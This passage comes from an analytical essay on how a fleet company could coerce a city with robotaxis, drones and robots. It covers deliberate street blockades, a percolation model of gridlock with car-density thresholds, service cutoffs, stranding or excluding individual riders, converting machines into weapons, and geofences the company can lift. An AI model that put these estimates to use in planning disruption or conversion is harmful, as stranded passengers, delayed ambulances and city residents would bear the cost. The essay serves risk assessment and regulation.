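A regulator could ask for a drill to test whether the controls work, since written policies won't show that. A shift manager, working alone, would try to send 60 empty cars to an unused parking lot while the regulator checked whether the software required a second person's approval.

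## What a fleet could do without being modified

Something close to that drill has already happened in San Francisco, though no regulator arranged it. At dusk one day in July 2025, 50 people went to the city's longest dead-end street and all ordered a Waymo at once. Nobody got in. Riley Walz, who organized the prank, wrote that the cars left after about 10 minutes and charged a $5 no-show fee, according to The Independent. *50 Waymos Sent to Dead-End SF Street in Prankster's DDoS Attack* (SFist, 2025) reports that Waymo then disabled rides within two blocks until the morning. *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered* (Hong, 2026) treats the prank as a security weakness but leaves out the two-block limit, which makes the shutdown sound much bigger than it was.

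The pranksters had no access to the fleet software and spent at most $250, so it is evidently easy to gather unmodified cars in one place. Keeping them there is harder if the operator wants them gone, but a company that gathered its own cars would want them to stay. It could also pressure the city more quietly, by withholding rides and deliveries or by singling out individual passengers.

### Blocking streets

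Robotaxis have blocked streets many times, but no company seems to have done it on purpose. These incidents give some idea of how much disruption a given number of cars can cause and how long it takes to clear them.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped on the roads of Wuhan, some of them in the middle lanes of ring roads. The police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Nobody answered Lu's calls to customer service. After half an hour, a recorded voice in the car mentioned a "network issue",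 and the car left the main carriageway only once its SOS system had responded. Other passengers said their SOS buttons didn't work at all, according to Tech Brew. Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars, but the police reported no injuries.

According to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), Baidu had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so roughly a tenth of the fleet caused the disruption in a city of more than 12 million people. The example city's 800 available cars would be nearly a hundred times as many per resident as the number that froze in Wuhan.

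The official response lasted much longer than the stoppage. Customer service soon said that operations had resumed, but in April the authorities suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan and stopped issuing new robotaxi permits across China, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. The permit halt also kept Baidu's competitors from adding cars. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that Baidu's shares fell 3.9 percent. Some cities have since started issuing permits again, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*, and Baidu's cars were still covering long distances in the third quarter. The stoppage was an accident, and a deliberate one would probably be punished more harshly.

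San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025 is a better guide to the example city, because the number of cars was almost the same. A substation fire cut power to roughly 30 percent of the city, and 829 Waymos operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) quotes Waymo's statement that its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the remote staff couldn't keep up, and cars waited where they stood.

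The best account of what followed is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which combines Waymo's figures with the city's own records. The cars stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. They eventually drove on by themselves in 96 percent of cases, but someone had to retrieve the car in as many as 64. A stopped Waymo made an ambulance 40 minutes late, another held up a transit vehicle for 41 minutes, and firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move one out of the way. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA thinks the true number was much higher, because staff had more urgent work than filing reports, but it admits that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

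The 1,593 figure counts stops, which did not all happen at once. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority's summary of a hearing on the power cut, mistakenly refers to "over 1500" stalled robotaxis. Waymo refused to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic. If the average stop lasted 10 minutes, about 24 cars were stopped at any given moment on average, and more at the worst times. A company that deliberately stopped all 800 of its cars would have more than 30 times as many in the road.

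Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. because the suspension didn't remove cars that were already stuck. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of those calls on hold, in one case for most of 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that service resumed on Sunday evening.

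On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the shuttle buses. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) cites a New York Times report that some people were stuck behind the cars for over three hours. Waymo blamed unplanned road closures, and the San Mateo Daily Journal notes that the size of the crowd was also delaying buses, so the cars weren't the only cause of the delays.

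Waymo's roadside crews cleared the cars with help from the city. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* describes tow trucks removing some cars that had run out of battery. Flat batteries may therefore make a blockade harder to clear instead of ending it.

In all of these cases the operator wanted its cars to move. When a robotaxi is in their way, San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals. If those fail, they ask the company through the car's speaker to move the car or release the controls to them. A company that had put the car there on purpose would presumably do neither. In December, 96 percent of the cars drove off by themselves, but in a deliberate blockade those cars would also stay where they were, and the city would have to tow them. If it could find 20 tow trucks and each cleared two cars an hour (both numbers are guesses), removing 800 cars would take 20 hours. With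 more trucks from neighboring cities, it could probably reopen its most important roads well before then.

The company could therefore block the streets for about a day, and probably only once, since the city would keep the cars. Ambulance patients, bus riders and the company's own passengers would suffer at least as much as the council members whose votes it wanted, and they would be furious with the company. Its staff might also go to prison. According to Gazetteer SF, San Francisco's district attorney tried to prosecute for false imprisonment seven of the protesters who blocked the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024, on the ground that they had kept people stuck in traffic. A threat to block the streets might still frighten a council, because one day is long enough for people to die waiting for an ambulance.

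### Whether 800 cars could gridlock a city

Each of the accidents affected only part of a city. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) estimates what it would take to stop a whole city by modeling what would happen in Manhattan if hackers disabled many connected cars at once. The model doesn't depend on who disables the cars, so it applies equally well to a company that stops its own.

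The researchers simulated a three-lane road on which drivers kept their distance and changed lanes when that helped, then stopped some of the cars at random. Traffic kept moving slowly in about 15 percent of the simulations and stopped completely in the other 85 percent, with very little between those two outcomes. The simulations included extreme cases in which every car on the road stopped, so the 85 percent isn't a forecast.

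The explanation comes from percolation theory, which physicists use to study how fluids pass through porous materials. *Collective behavior and emergent risks* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2017) explains that water gets through a porous rock as long as the pores form at least one continuous path across it. Traffic gets past stopped cars in the same way, by weaving between them. The road is blocked when stopped cars happen to line up across all the lanes with gaps too small for another car to get through. An ordinary jam behind a breakdown instead builds up gradually as more traffic arrives.

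For a two-lane road, the probability that the road is blocked is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^(n²), with q = (s/L)(2 − s/L)

Here n is the number of stopped cars in each lane, L is the length of the road, and s is the 14 meters a car needs to change lanes between two stopped cars. The chance that a given pair of stopped cars, one in each lane, is close enough together to block the road is q, and the number of such pairs is n². On one kilometer of two-lane road with six stopped cars in each lane, q is about 2.8 percent and there are 36 pairs, so the road is blocked about 64 percent of the time. Adding a third lane, also with six stopped cars, lowers this to about 15 percent under the full version of the formula.

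Vivek and colleagues then took a map of Manhattan, marked each street as open or blocked according to these probabilities, and checked which intersections drivers could still travel between. The table shows the results as the number of stopped cars rose. Its last column applies their densities to the example city, assuming it has 5,000 lane-kilometers of road (a kilometer of four-lane road counts as four). That figure is a guess, and probably low for a city of a million people.

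| Stopped cars per lane-kilometer | Effect in the Manhattan model | Cars needed in the example city |
|---|---|---|
| up to about 10 | small areas cut off, nearly every emergency service still within reach | up to 50,000 |
| about 13 | the street network breaks into separate pieces | 65,000 |
| about 20 | almost every road blocked | 100,000 |
| about 30 | hospitals and fire stations reachable only from their own intersections | 150,000 |

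The example city's 800 cars come to 0.16 per lane-kilometer, about one-eightieth of the density at which Manhattan's street network breaks up. A company would need about 65,000 cars to gridlock the city in this way, many times the size of any robotaxi fleet. The 800 cars could reach that density on only about 62 lane-kilometers, or a little over 1 percent of the roads.

Blocking even one percent of the roads can seriously affect the people who live there. In one run of the model, 2,500 stopped cars scattered at random across Manhattan left more than 95 percent of the island's streets connected, but blocked over 70 percent of those in the neighborhood just south of Central Park. Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) reports that stalling 10 percent of all cars in Manhattan at rush hour would be enough to delay emergency vehicles, and stalling 20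 percent would stop traffic altogether.

The model probably understates the danger in some ways. It places the stopped cars at random, but a company could choose where its cars stopped. It also leaves out the traffic that spills from blocked roads onto open ones. Peter Yunker, one of the physicists, said that including such things would significantly lower the number of cars needed, and that cities without Manhattan's regular grid might be easier to paralyze.

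In other ways the model overstates the danger. Nobody in it tows a car away, drives over a curb or directs traffic around an obstacle. The formula also counts every single-lane street as blocked once any cars have stopped, however far apart they are. There is no real event to compare the model with, because New York never has more than about 30 traffic accidents at once. These errors seem unlikely to add up to a factor of 80, so I would assume that a fleet of this size could not gridlock the whole city but could easily cause serious local disruption.

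Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing connected cars among separate networks. If Manhattan had 20 networks, each serving 5 percent of its connected cars, disabling any one of them would have less than a 10 percent chance of breaking up the street network. A city could get some of the same protection by licensing several robotaxi companies instead of one, as long as they don't all depend on the same software supplier.

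### Withholding a service

A company can also hurt a city that depends on its fleet by withdrawing the service. Waymo was providing about 500,000 paid rides a week in the spring of 2026, according to Tech Brew. That is roughly 24 rides per car per day if it had about 3,000 cars. At that rate, the example city's fleet would provide 24,000 rides a day, which is less than 1 percent of all trips if a million people each make three trips a day. Withdrawing the fleet would lose the company about $480,000 a day in revenue, assuming $20 a ride.

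San Francisco went without Waymo for about a day in December 2025, and in its filing the city complained about the cars in the road, not about missed rides. Cities can also choose not to become dependent. Hong reports that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has refused to renew Waymo's license, citing the interests of taxi drivers, so Waymo could put little pressure on the city by threatening to leave.

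Even when the totals are small, some people may depend on the service completely, such as a patient whose medicine arrives by drone or a night-shift worker whose bus route no longer exists. They would feel the pressure from the first day. A hospital that used the company's humanoids to move supplies might manage for a week with extra staff, but not indefinitely.

The best-known case of remote disabling involved farm machinery. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 John Deere machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. The thieves moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where they found that the machines had been locked remotely. A local businessman told CNN that the thieves were looking for a way around the lock, and that they could make money even by selling the machines for parts.

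The lock worked remotely, even though the thieves had the tractors, and it cost its users almost nothing. But by Wertheimer's test it wasn't coercion, because the thieves had no right to working tractors. Sending the same command to a farmer's combine during harvest, over a repair dispute, could be coercion. A few days without a combine can cost a farmer much of a year's income, while the manufacturer would lose one customer's goodwill.

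A company can do more when its customer has no substitute. For example, Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, soon after Russia's invasion in February 2022. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that SpaceX had refused an emergency request to activate it because doing so would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had also taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

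The correction matters for the question of coercion because it means SpaceX had declined to extend a service, not cut one off. In July 2025, however, Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that SpaceX staff had cut coverage on Musk's orders in parts of Ukraine, including Kherson, during a counteroffensive in the fall of 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report was right, a company's decision disrupted a national army's operation within hours, though the aim was apparently to prevent escalation and not to extract anything from Ukraine.

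SpaceX seems to have faced few consequences for any of this. In 2023 the US Defense Department signed a contract to buy Starlink service for Ukraine, which suggests that a customer without an alternative may respond to a cutoff by negotiating better terms instead of leaving. Robotaxi customers have alternatives while people still own cars and the buses still run. After ten years of cheap rides, a city might depend on the company, and it would have little reason to notice until someone cut off the service or threatened to.

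### Holding or excluding one person

On 6 July 2026, two 15-year-olds were drinking and shooting water beads out of a Waymo in San Mateo, south of San Francisco. Waymo called the police and remotely sent the car to a parking lot (Ding, 2026, *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo*). Police said Waymo's operator told the passengers that the car was having problems and was disabled (Fox 11 Los Angeles, *Teens detained in California after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns in Waymo*). Officers then surrounded the car, several with their weapons drawn. They detained the teenagers without arresting them and released them to their parents.

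It isn't clear that Waymo "held" anyone. An early report, Hot 105 FM's *Waymo car delivers misbehaving teens to California police*, cites a local television station that said Waymo had locked the doors, but the police said the pair "were not locked in and had every ability to exit the vehicle". The Next Web's *A Waymo called the cops on two teens* (2026) calls the story about mechanical trouble an apparent ploy to keep the teens there until officers arrived.

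NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the police defended the stop as "wholly appropriate" because the caller had described a gun going off in a moving vehicle whose occupants might be drunk. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told NPR that a company watching its passengers is much like a taxi driver glancing in the rearview mirror. Some commenters on the police department's post were less comfortable with a private company delivering its passengers to the police, which is a separate issue from what happens to the video.

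Schneier's comparison works well for the decision to call the police. A taxi driver who thought a passenger was firing a gun would surely call them too, and might well invent a breakdown. But a taxi driver can't make that choice for every car in the city, or make it from an office where the passengers can't argue back. The invented breakdown was deception rather than coercion by the definition used here, because nobody threatened the teenagers. Sending a moving car somewhere its passengers haven't chosen is closer to force, because they can't safely get out until it stops.

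A car can also trap someone without locking its doors. Lu Guanggu could open the door in Wuhan, but outside was fast traffic on an elevated highway. Tesla's remote staff can lock a car's doors, though a passenger may still be able to open them from the inside.

If about half of the example city's available cars have riders, the company could in principle strand about 400 groups of passengers at once. Police would see that as mass kidnapping, and it would end the business. Stranding one person for 20 minutes would do the company almost no harm, because it would look like a fault. Riders book through personal accounts, so the company would know whose trip it was interrupting and could single out a council member or a reporter. This kind of pressure is therefore far more selective than a blockade.

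A company could exclude someone even more easily, and a ride company has already done something similar to public officials. In March 2017 The New York Times revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to avoid inspectors. In 2014, officials in Portland, Oregon, tried to catch Uber operating without permission. The app showed them imaginary cars, and the real drivers they managed to hail soon canceled. Uber at first defended the program as a way to deny rides to people who violated its terms of service, but within a week it said it would stop using the program against officials.

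Greyball lasted for years because its targets didn't know about it, but it couldn't have coerced them for the same reason. A council member who thinks the app is broken has no reason to change a vote. To make a threat, the company would have to tell the council member why the cars had stopped coming, and the council member could then show that message to a prosecutor.

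## What it takes to turn commercial machines into weapons

A company can re-task its fleet remotely, but to arm it, the company would have to convert the machines one by one and obtain weapons for them. Insurgents and armies have converted commercial drones for about a decade, and their results have depended at least as much on how they were organized as on the drones.

### Hobby drones over Mosul

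In October 2016, two Kurdish soldiers in Iraq were examining a small drone when a bomb hidden inside it exploded and killed them. The drone came from the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held large parts of Iraq and Syria. Within months the group was dropping small munitions from modified four-rotor hobby drones. At the peak in spring 2017, during the battle for Mosul, it carried out 60 to more than 100 of these attacks a month, according to *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018).

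General Raymond Thomas, who commanded US special operations forces, said that 70 drones appeared within 24 hours early that year and that the Iraqi effort "nearly came to a screeching halt". At one point 12 were overhead. American aircraft controlled the sky above the drones, but the troops below could only shoot at them with small arms.

The drones killed few people, and the advantage didn't last. In September, after the group had lost Mosul, there were only seven reported sightings. Rassler reasonably argues that the fear the drones caused should count too, and fear may matter most for coercion.

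The modifications were simple, but the campaign required complex organization. The Islamic State probably planned it for at least a year. It bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, partly through firms that two Bangladeshi brothers had set up, and it ran its manufacturing centrally. Investigators traced nine captured drones to other sellers, so this account may be incomplete.

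A delivery company would already have the drones, which the Islamic State had to smuggle. At 20 flights a day each, the example city's 160 available drones would make 3,200 flights a day, roughly a thousand times the group's peak rate of attacks. But the company would have no munitions, and no territory where its workshops were safe from the police. Stratfor (2017), a geopolitical analysis firm, expected the technique to spread but thought it would be hard to copy outside the group's territory.

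A single attack needs much less. In August 2018, two drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas in an apparent attempt to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Maduro was unhurt, but several soldiers were injured. The attackers did not need to repair anything or fly a second time. Speckhard and Shajkovci (2019) cite the attack as evidence of the danger from unmanned aircraft.

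### Why armies moved on from converted drones

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, both armies used commercial quadcopters, first mainly to find targets and then also to attack them. Ukrainians also armed larger agricultural drones. Pavlo Yelizarov, a television producer, converted a smuggled one. According to a column in Daily Maverick, a South African news site, his effort grew into Lasar's Group, a drone unit credited with destroying more than $13 billion worth of Russian equipment, though wartime damage claims are hard to check.

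The Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research group, estimated that in the first months of the war the average Ukrainian quadcopter lasted about three flights. At that rate, the example city's 160 drones would make about 480 flights in total. They would probably last longer against police, who don't have an army's guns and jammers, but the police could close the drones' bases.

Ukraine had about 10 drone manufacturers before the war and now has several hundred, which made an estimated 4.5 million drones in 2025. That is 200 drones, the example city's entire delivery fleet, every 23 minutes. By then, by most estimates, drones were causing the majority of casualties at the front. Both armies still use commercial quadcopters, especially for observation, but most of their attack drones are purpose-built. Many of these contain the same Chinese motors and cameras as civilian drones,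 so the armies now convert commercial parts more often than whole machines.

One reason for the change is that a delivery drone has to fly thousands of times without hurting anyone, and the equipment that makes this possible is wasted on a weapon that will fly once. Another is that supply was unreliable. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones, suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022.

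The most important reason may be jamming, which cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Kateryna Bezsudna, who runs a program for Ukrainian defense start-ups, says a company has about six months to get a product working before Russia finds a countermeasure. A delivery company could send its drones new software overnight but would have to replace their radios by hand.

*On the Horizon*, a 2025 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that the war is making it easier for extremist groups to use drones in large numbers, at higher speeds and over longer distances. If so, Stratfor's reassurance from 2017 is out of date. The same trend makes a delivery fleet less attractive as a source of weapons, because cheap drones designed as weapons would be an alternative.

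Commercial vehicles can be useful to an attacker even if nobody arms them. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 attack drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. One of the bases was more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. The drones were purpose-built, but the trucks were ordinary, and their drivers reportedly didn't know what they were carrying. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10 of them.

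President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation took more than 18 months to prepare. It would have been hard to repeat, because Russia started searching trucks. A robotaxi or delivery van could carry somebody else's weapon in much the same way, with or without the company's knowledge.

### Armed robots on the ground

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). The vast majority were supply runs, because Russian drones had made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. Units earn points toward new equipment for each mission they log, which gives them a reason to log every trip, but the increase is too large for more thorough logging to explain.

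These ground robots are mostly purpose-built. Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 in the first seven months of the year, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*. It needs so many partly because both sides destroy them quickly. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but the Ukrainian General Staff's own count is only 3,213 for the whole war (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*).

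Robots seem to be much better at carrying supplies than at taking ground. According to Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026), Ukraine sent 28 armed robots toward Russian lines without soldiers in the fall of 2026, and Russian drones defeated them. Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* attributes the story to the Russian side, which had an obvious interest in telling it. But a Ukrainian brigade said in July 2025 that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots with no infantry present. This was plainly coercion by machine, but the soldiers surrendered because they had already seen what those machines could do.

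Four-legged robots have attracted more attention than their military record justifies. Ghost Robotics, an American manufacturer, exhibited one with a rifle in 2021, and China's army showed another during exercises in Cambodia in 2024. Several manufacturers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, have pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. The exhibitions prove that a robot of this size can carry a gun, but they are little evidence that a group of them could control a street.

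### Airliners as bombers

Governments faced a similar problem at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932. Many people in Britain feared a "knock-out blow", a bombing campaign so destructive that a country would surrender within days or weeks (Holman 2009, *World police for world peace*). Abolishing bombers everywhere was an obvious remedy, but the country with the most airliners might then be able to convert them into a new bomber force and attack neighbors that had none.

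P. R. C. Groves, a former British air officer, argued in 1922 that any efficient airliner could become an efficient bomber, because an airplane that could carry passengers could carry the same weight of bombs just as far and as fast. This was plausible then because some airliners were converted bombers left over from the First World War. Airminded (2006), a blog by the historian Brett Holman, adds that people thought the conversion might take only days or even hours, which would make any count of a country's bombers unreliable. The British worried most about Germany, which had the busiest airlines in central Europe even though the peace treaty banned its air force.

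In a November 1932 speech to Parliament, published as *The Air Threat*, former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that if the world abolished its air forces, "in civil aviation you have your potential bombers".

France proposed that only international bodies should own large transport aircraft, and that the League of Nations should have a permanent right to requisition this fleet. The League's *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) argued that putting weapons on a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. The French defined "large" by weight but left the limit blank. They admitted that weight might be a poor test of which aircraft were dangerous, and suggested that engine power might have to count too.

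The American figures illustrate the difficulty. The United States had 10,673 civil airplanes at the start of 1932, according to the League of Nations' *Collection of Replies to the Questionnaires* (1932). Only 885 of the licensed ones were land planes with closed cabins and at least five seats, and most of the rest were small machines with open cockpits. The American government also said that it didn't encourage companies to build military features into their aircraft or ask whether they had.

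According to de Madariaga's *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (1932), a subcommittee had drafted rules on civil aviation's equipment, staff, subsidies and publicity by October, but the delegates still couldn't agree on which weapons were offensive. The following February the British delegate, Anthony Eden, warned of "stark tragedy" if nobody regulated aviation. The American delegate replied that his country's geography made international control neither feasible nor desirable, according to the Press Association's *Regulation of Aviation*.

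In April 1933 Argentina, Canada, Japan and the United States formally rejected such control outside Europe, according to the British Parliament's record (Hansard, 1934). The conference's Air Commission had already met for the last time on 17 March, as a minister later confirmed (Hansard, 1936).

Some of the alarm was based on impossible numbers. In a parliamentary debate, a British MP warned that a German airliner, the D2000, could drop 30 tons of bombs on London in one raid (Hansard, 1933). The aircraft with that registration was a Junkers G 38, which weighed only about 24 tonnes fully loaded.

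When war came in 1939, no country sent out fleets of airliners converted into bombers. Airminded's main explanation is that airlines wanted aircraft that were cheap to run, while air forces wanted bombers that could reach a target and escape quickly. By the late 1930s, most airliners were so slow that they would have been easy targets for fighters. Holman (2013), in *The Shadow of the Airliner*, calls the commercial bomber "a mirage" that nonetheless affected the debate about disarmament.

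However, the first modern bombers of Germany's new air force were converted Junkers Ju 52 transports, according to *Some German Military Types* (1939), and Germany used Ju 52s to bomb targets in Spain and Poland. It also turned the design of the Focke-Wulf Condor airliner into a bomber that sank Allied ships. But Germany built these aircraft for its air force and didn't take them from an airline, so they are better evidence that an aircraft industry could switch to weapons than that an airline could.

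The Ju 52 filled a gap until better bombers arrived, much as hobby drones did in Ukraine. Airliners failed as bombers mainly against fighters, and city police have nothing equivalent, so the comparison is less reassuring for a city. Groves judged weapons by carrying capacity alone, and a council that looked only at a drone's payload would make the same mistake.

### What a company would still need

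Any organization that wants to use converted machines more than once needs munitions, trained staff, repairs, communications that survive jamming, and practice. The table compares what an army, an insurgent group and a fleet company typically have.

| Requirement | Army | Insurgent group | Fleet company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions | its own stocks | captured, smuggled or homemade | normally none, and no legal way to arm its fleet |
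| Trained staff | soldiers under orders | committed members | skilled technicians who took a civilian job |
| Repair | military workshops | hidden workshops with few spare parts | depots, spare parts and good records |
| Communications | military systems that change constantly | improvised | mostly commercial networks that the authorities can cut |
| Practice | training grounds and combat | combat | thousands of civilian trips, none with weapons |

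The company is best equipped for repair. It may also have better engineers than many armies, and their skills can be useful for making weapons even when the company's machines are not. Daily Maverick reports that Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who co-founded the pet camera company Petcube, developed guidance for military drones after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, using what he knew about recognizing movement and sending video over poor connections.

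The company's main weaknesses are munitions and people. Since 2018, American law has prohibited flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without authorization from the Federal Aviation Administration, so even a test flight would normally be illegal. Technicians would have a good reason to refuse because, unlike soldiers, they would be breaking the law if they obeyed.

Insurgents can accept the risk of being caught because the state is already trying to kill or imprison them. A company has far more to lose, and its insurers and lenders would abandon it as soon as the story came out.

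How long conversion takes also depends on what the organization already has. In July 2016 the Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. They improvised this within hours because they already had a robot, explosives and trained staff. A fleet company starting with only the machines would more likely need months, though the Islamic State and Ukraine are imperfect guides because both had to work under attack.

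This estimate would be wrong for a company that already handles weapons. Wagner, a Russian private military company, mutinied in June 2023 and sent an armed column toward Moscow. It could do this because the Russian state had armed and paid it for years. An assessor should check whether the fleet's owner, or another company in the same group, makes weapons or has armed staff. If so, most of the table's last column no longer applies.

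### Machines designed for private use of force

A company can avoid conversion by building a machine designed to use force. On 2 June 2022, Axon announced plans for a drone that could fire a Taser, the company's electric stun weapon. The announcement came nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, wanted to station the drones in schools, where a remote operator could use them to stop an attacker.

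A few weeks earlier, Axon's own AI ethics board had voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial with police. After the announcement, nine board members resigned, and Axon halted the project within days. Critics worried partly about surveillance and partly about how easily the drones might spread from schools to other places.

The idea has since returned in a different form. Since 2025, the Texas company Campus Guardian Angel has been demonstrating and testing drones that are kept in boxes inside schools. In a shooting, pilots in a central office would fly them at the attacker to distract them, spray them with an irritant or ram them. Florida set aside about $557,000 for trials in three school districts. The company says the drones would reach an attacker within seconds, much sooner than the police, which is a strong argument for using them when a school is under attack.

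These drones carry less than a delivery drone and can't travel far, but they would be easier to use for coercion because the company already has most of what someone converting a delivery drone would lack. It can legally obtain what its drones fire, it employs pilots who have practiced hitting people, and it has a school's permission to keep the drones indoors. The same pilots could serve many schools, so somebody who took over the control room might be able to use the drones in all of them.

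So far there are few of these drones, and they are meant to stop people without killing them. A permit could keep it that way by limiting where the drones may operate and requiring a police officer or school official to unlock them for each emergency.

### How near each machine is to a weapon

The next table is for a company with no weapons business. It separates a single attack from force that the company could keep up for days against police.

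| Machine | A single attack | Sustained force |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | very near: a car can kill without conversion | far, except as an obstacle |
| Delivery drone | near, if somebody supplies a munition | far: needs munitions, crews and safe bases |
| Warehouse robot | far: can't leave its floor | far |
| Humanoid | uncertain: can hold objects, but is slow and often weak | far |
| Four-legged robot | fairly near: manufacturers have shown armed versions | far: short running time and few machines |
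| School security drone | already able to use limited force indoors | limited to the buildings where it is installed |

Unlike most of the machines in this section, a robotaxi could be used as a weapon without physical modification. On 1 January 2025, a man killed 14 people in New Orleans by driving an unmodified rented pickup truck into a crowd. A robotaxi is heavy enough to do the same, and the main safeguard is driving software that brakes for people. Whether the heaviest machines in a fleet could become weapons therefore depends more on the company that writes their software than on anyone who could modify the vehicles.

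## Whether geofences and firmware limits bind the company

The company that writes a fleet's driving software usually also sets the limits in it. If a council member asks what would stop the example city's cars from driving onto a runway, the company will probably mention its geofence. A geofence is a good safeguard against a careless customer but a poor one against the company, because the company can change the boundary.

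### How a geofence works

A geofenced machine first works out where it is. A small drone relies mainly on satellite positioning, while a robotaxi also matches its sensor readings to a detailed map. The machine then compares its position with a stored map of zones, and a rule in its software determines what happens at a zone's boundary. For a drone, the rule might warn the pilot, prevent takeoff or stop the drone in midair. For a robotaxi, it prevents the car from planning a route across the boundary.

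| Part | Customer | Company that signs the software | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position fix | only by tampering | can change how the machine calculates it | no |
| Map of zones | can ask for an exception | yes | can publish zones, but the company has to load them |
| Rule at the edge | only by tampering | yes | can require a rule, but the company has to write it |

Firmware, the built-in software that runs a machine's hardware, often contains other limits, such as a drone's maximum height or a robot's top speed. Many machines reject firmware that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature. A customer would have to hack such a machine to remove a limit, but the manufacturer can sign a new version without the limit.

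These limits therefore bind a fleet company only if another company built its machines. If the example city's company bought its drones, it is bound by the manufacturer's limits like any other customer, but it can lift the limits itself if it makes its own drones, as Wing and Zipline do.

### How DJI removed its locks

DJI began building no-fly zones around airports into its drones in 2013, though no American law required it. In January 2015 one of its drones crashed on the White House lawn. Within days the company announced an update that would stop its drones from taking off in most of Washington. A later system, GEO, let customers with verified accounts unlock some zones themselves and apply to DJI to unlock others.

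DJI has also used geofences in war zones. In April 2017, at the height of the Islamic State's drone attacks, the technology news site The Register reported that DJI had turned large parts of Iraq and Syria into no-fly zones. How much this helped is unclear, because some users had altered software that ignored the zones, and the zones also applied to Iraqi soldiers who flew DJI drones. When Ukraine asked for help against Russian drones in March 2022, DJI offered to geofence the whole country but warned that this would affect Ukraine's DJI drones too.

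For assessing coercion, who imposed these zones may matter more than how many drones they stopped. A company in Shenzhen changed what people in Iraq and Syria could do with drones they already owned.

On 13 January 2025 DJI announced that its software would no longer stop its drones from flying in most restricted zones in the United States. Pilots would instead see a warning they could dismiss, based on maps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). DJI argued that pilots are responsible for flying legally and that the FAA had never required geofencing. It added that the authorities could now find offenders through Remote ID, the identity and position signal that most drones must broadcast. The geofences had also delayed pilots who had official permission to fly but still needed DJI to unlock the zone.

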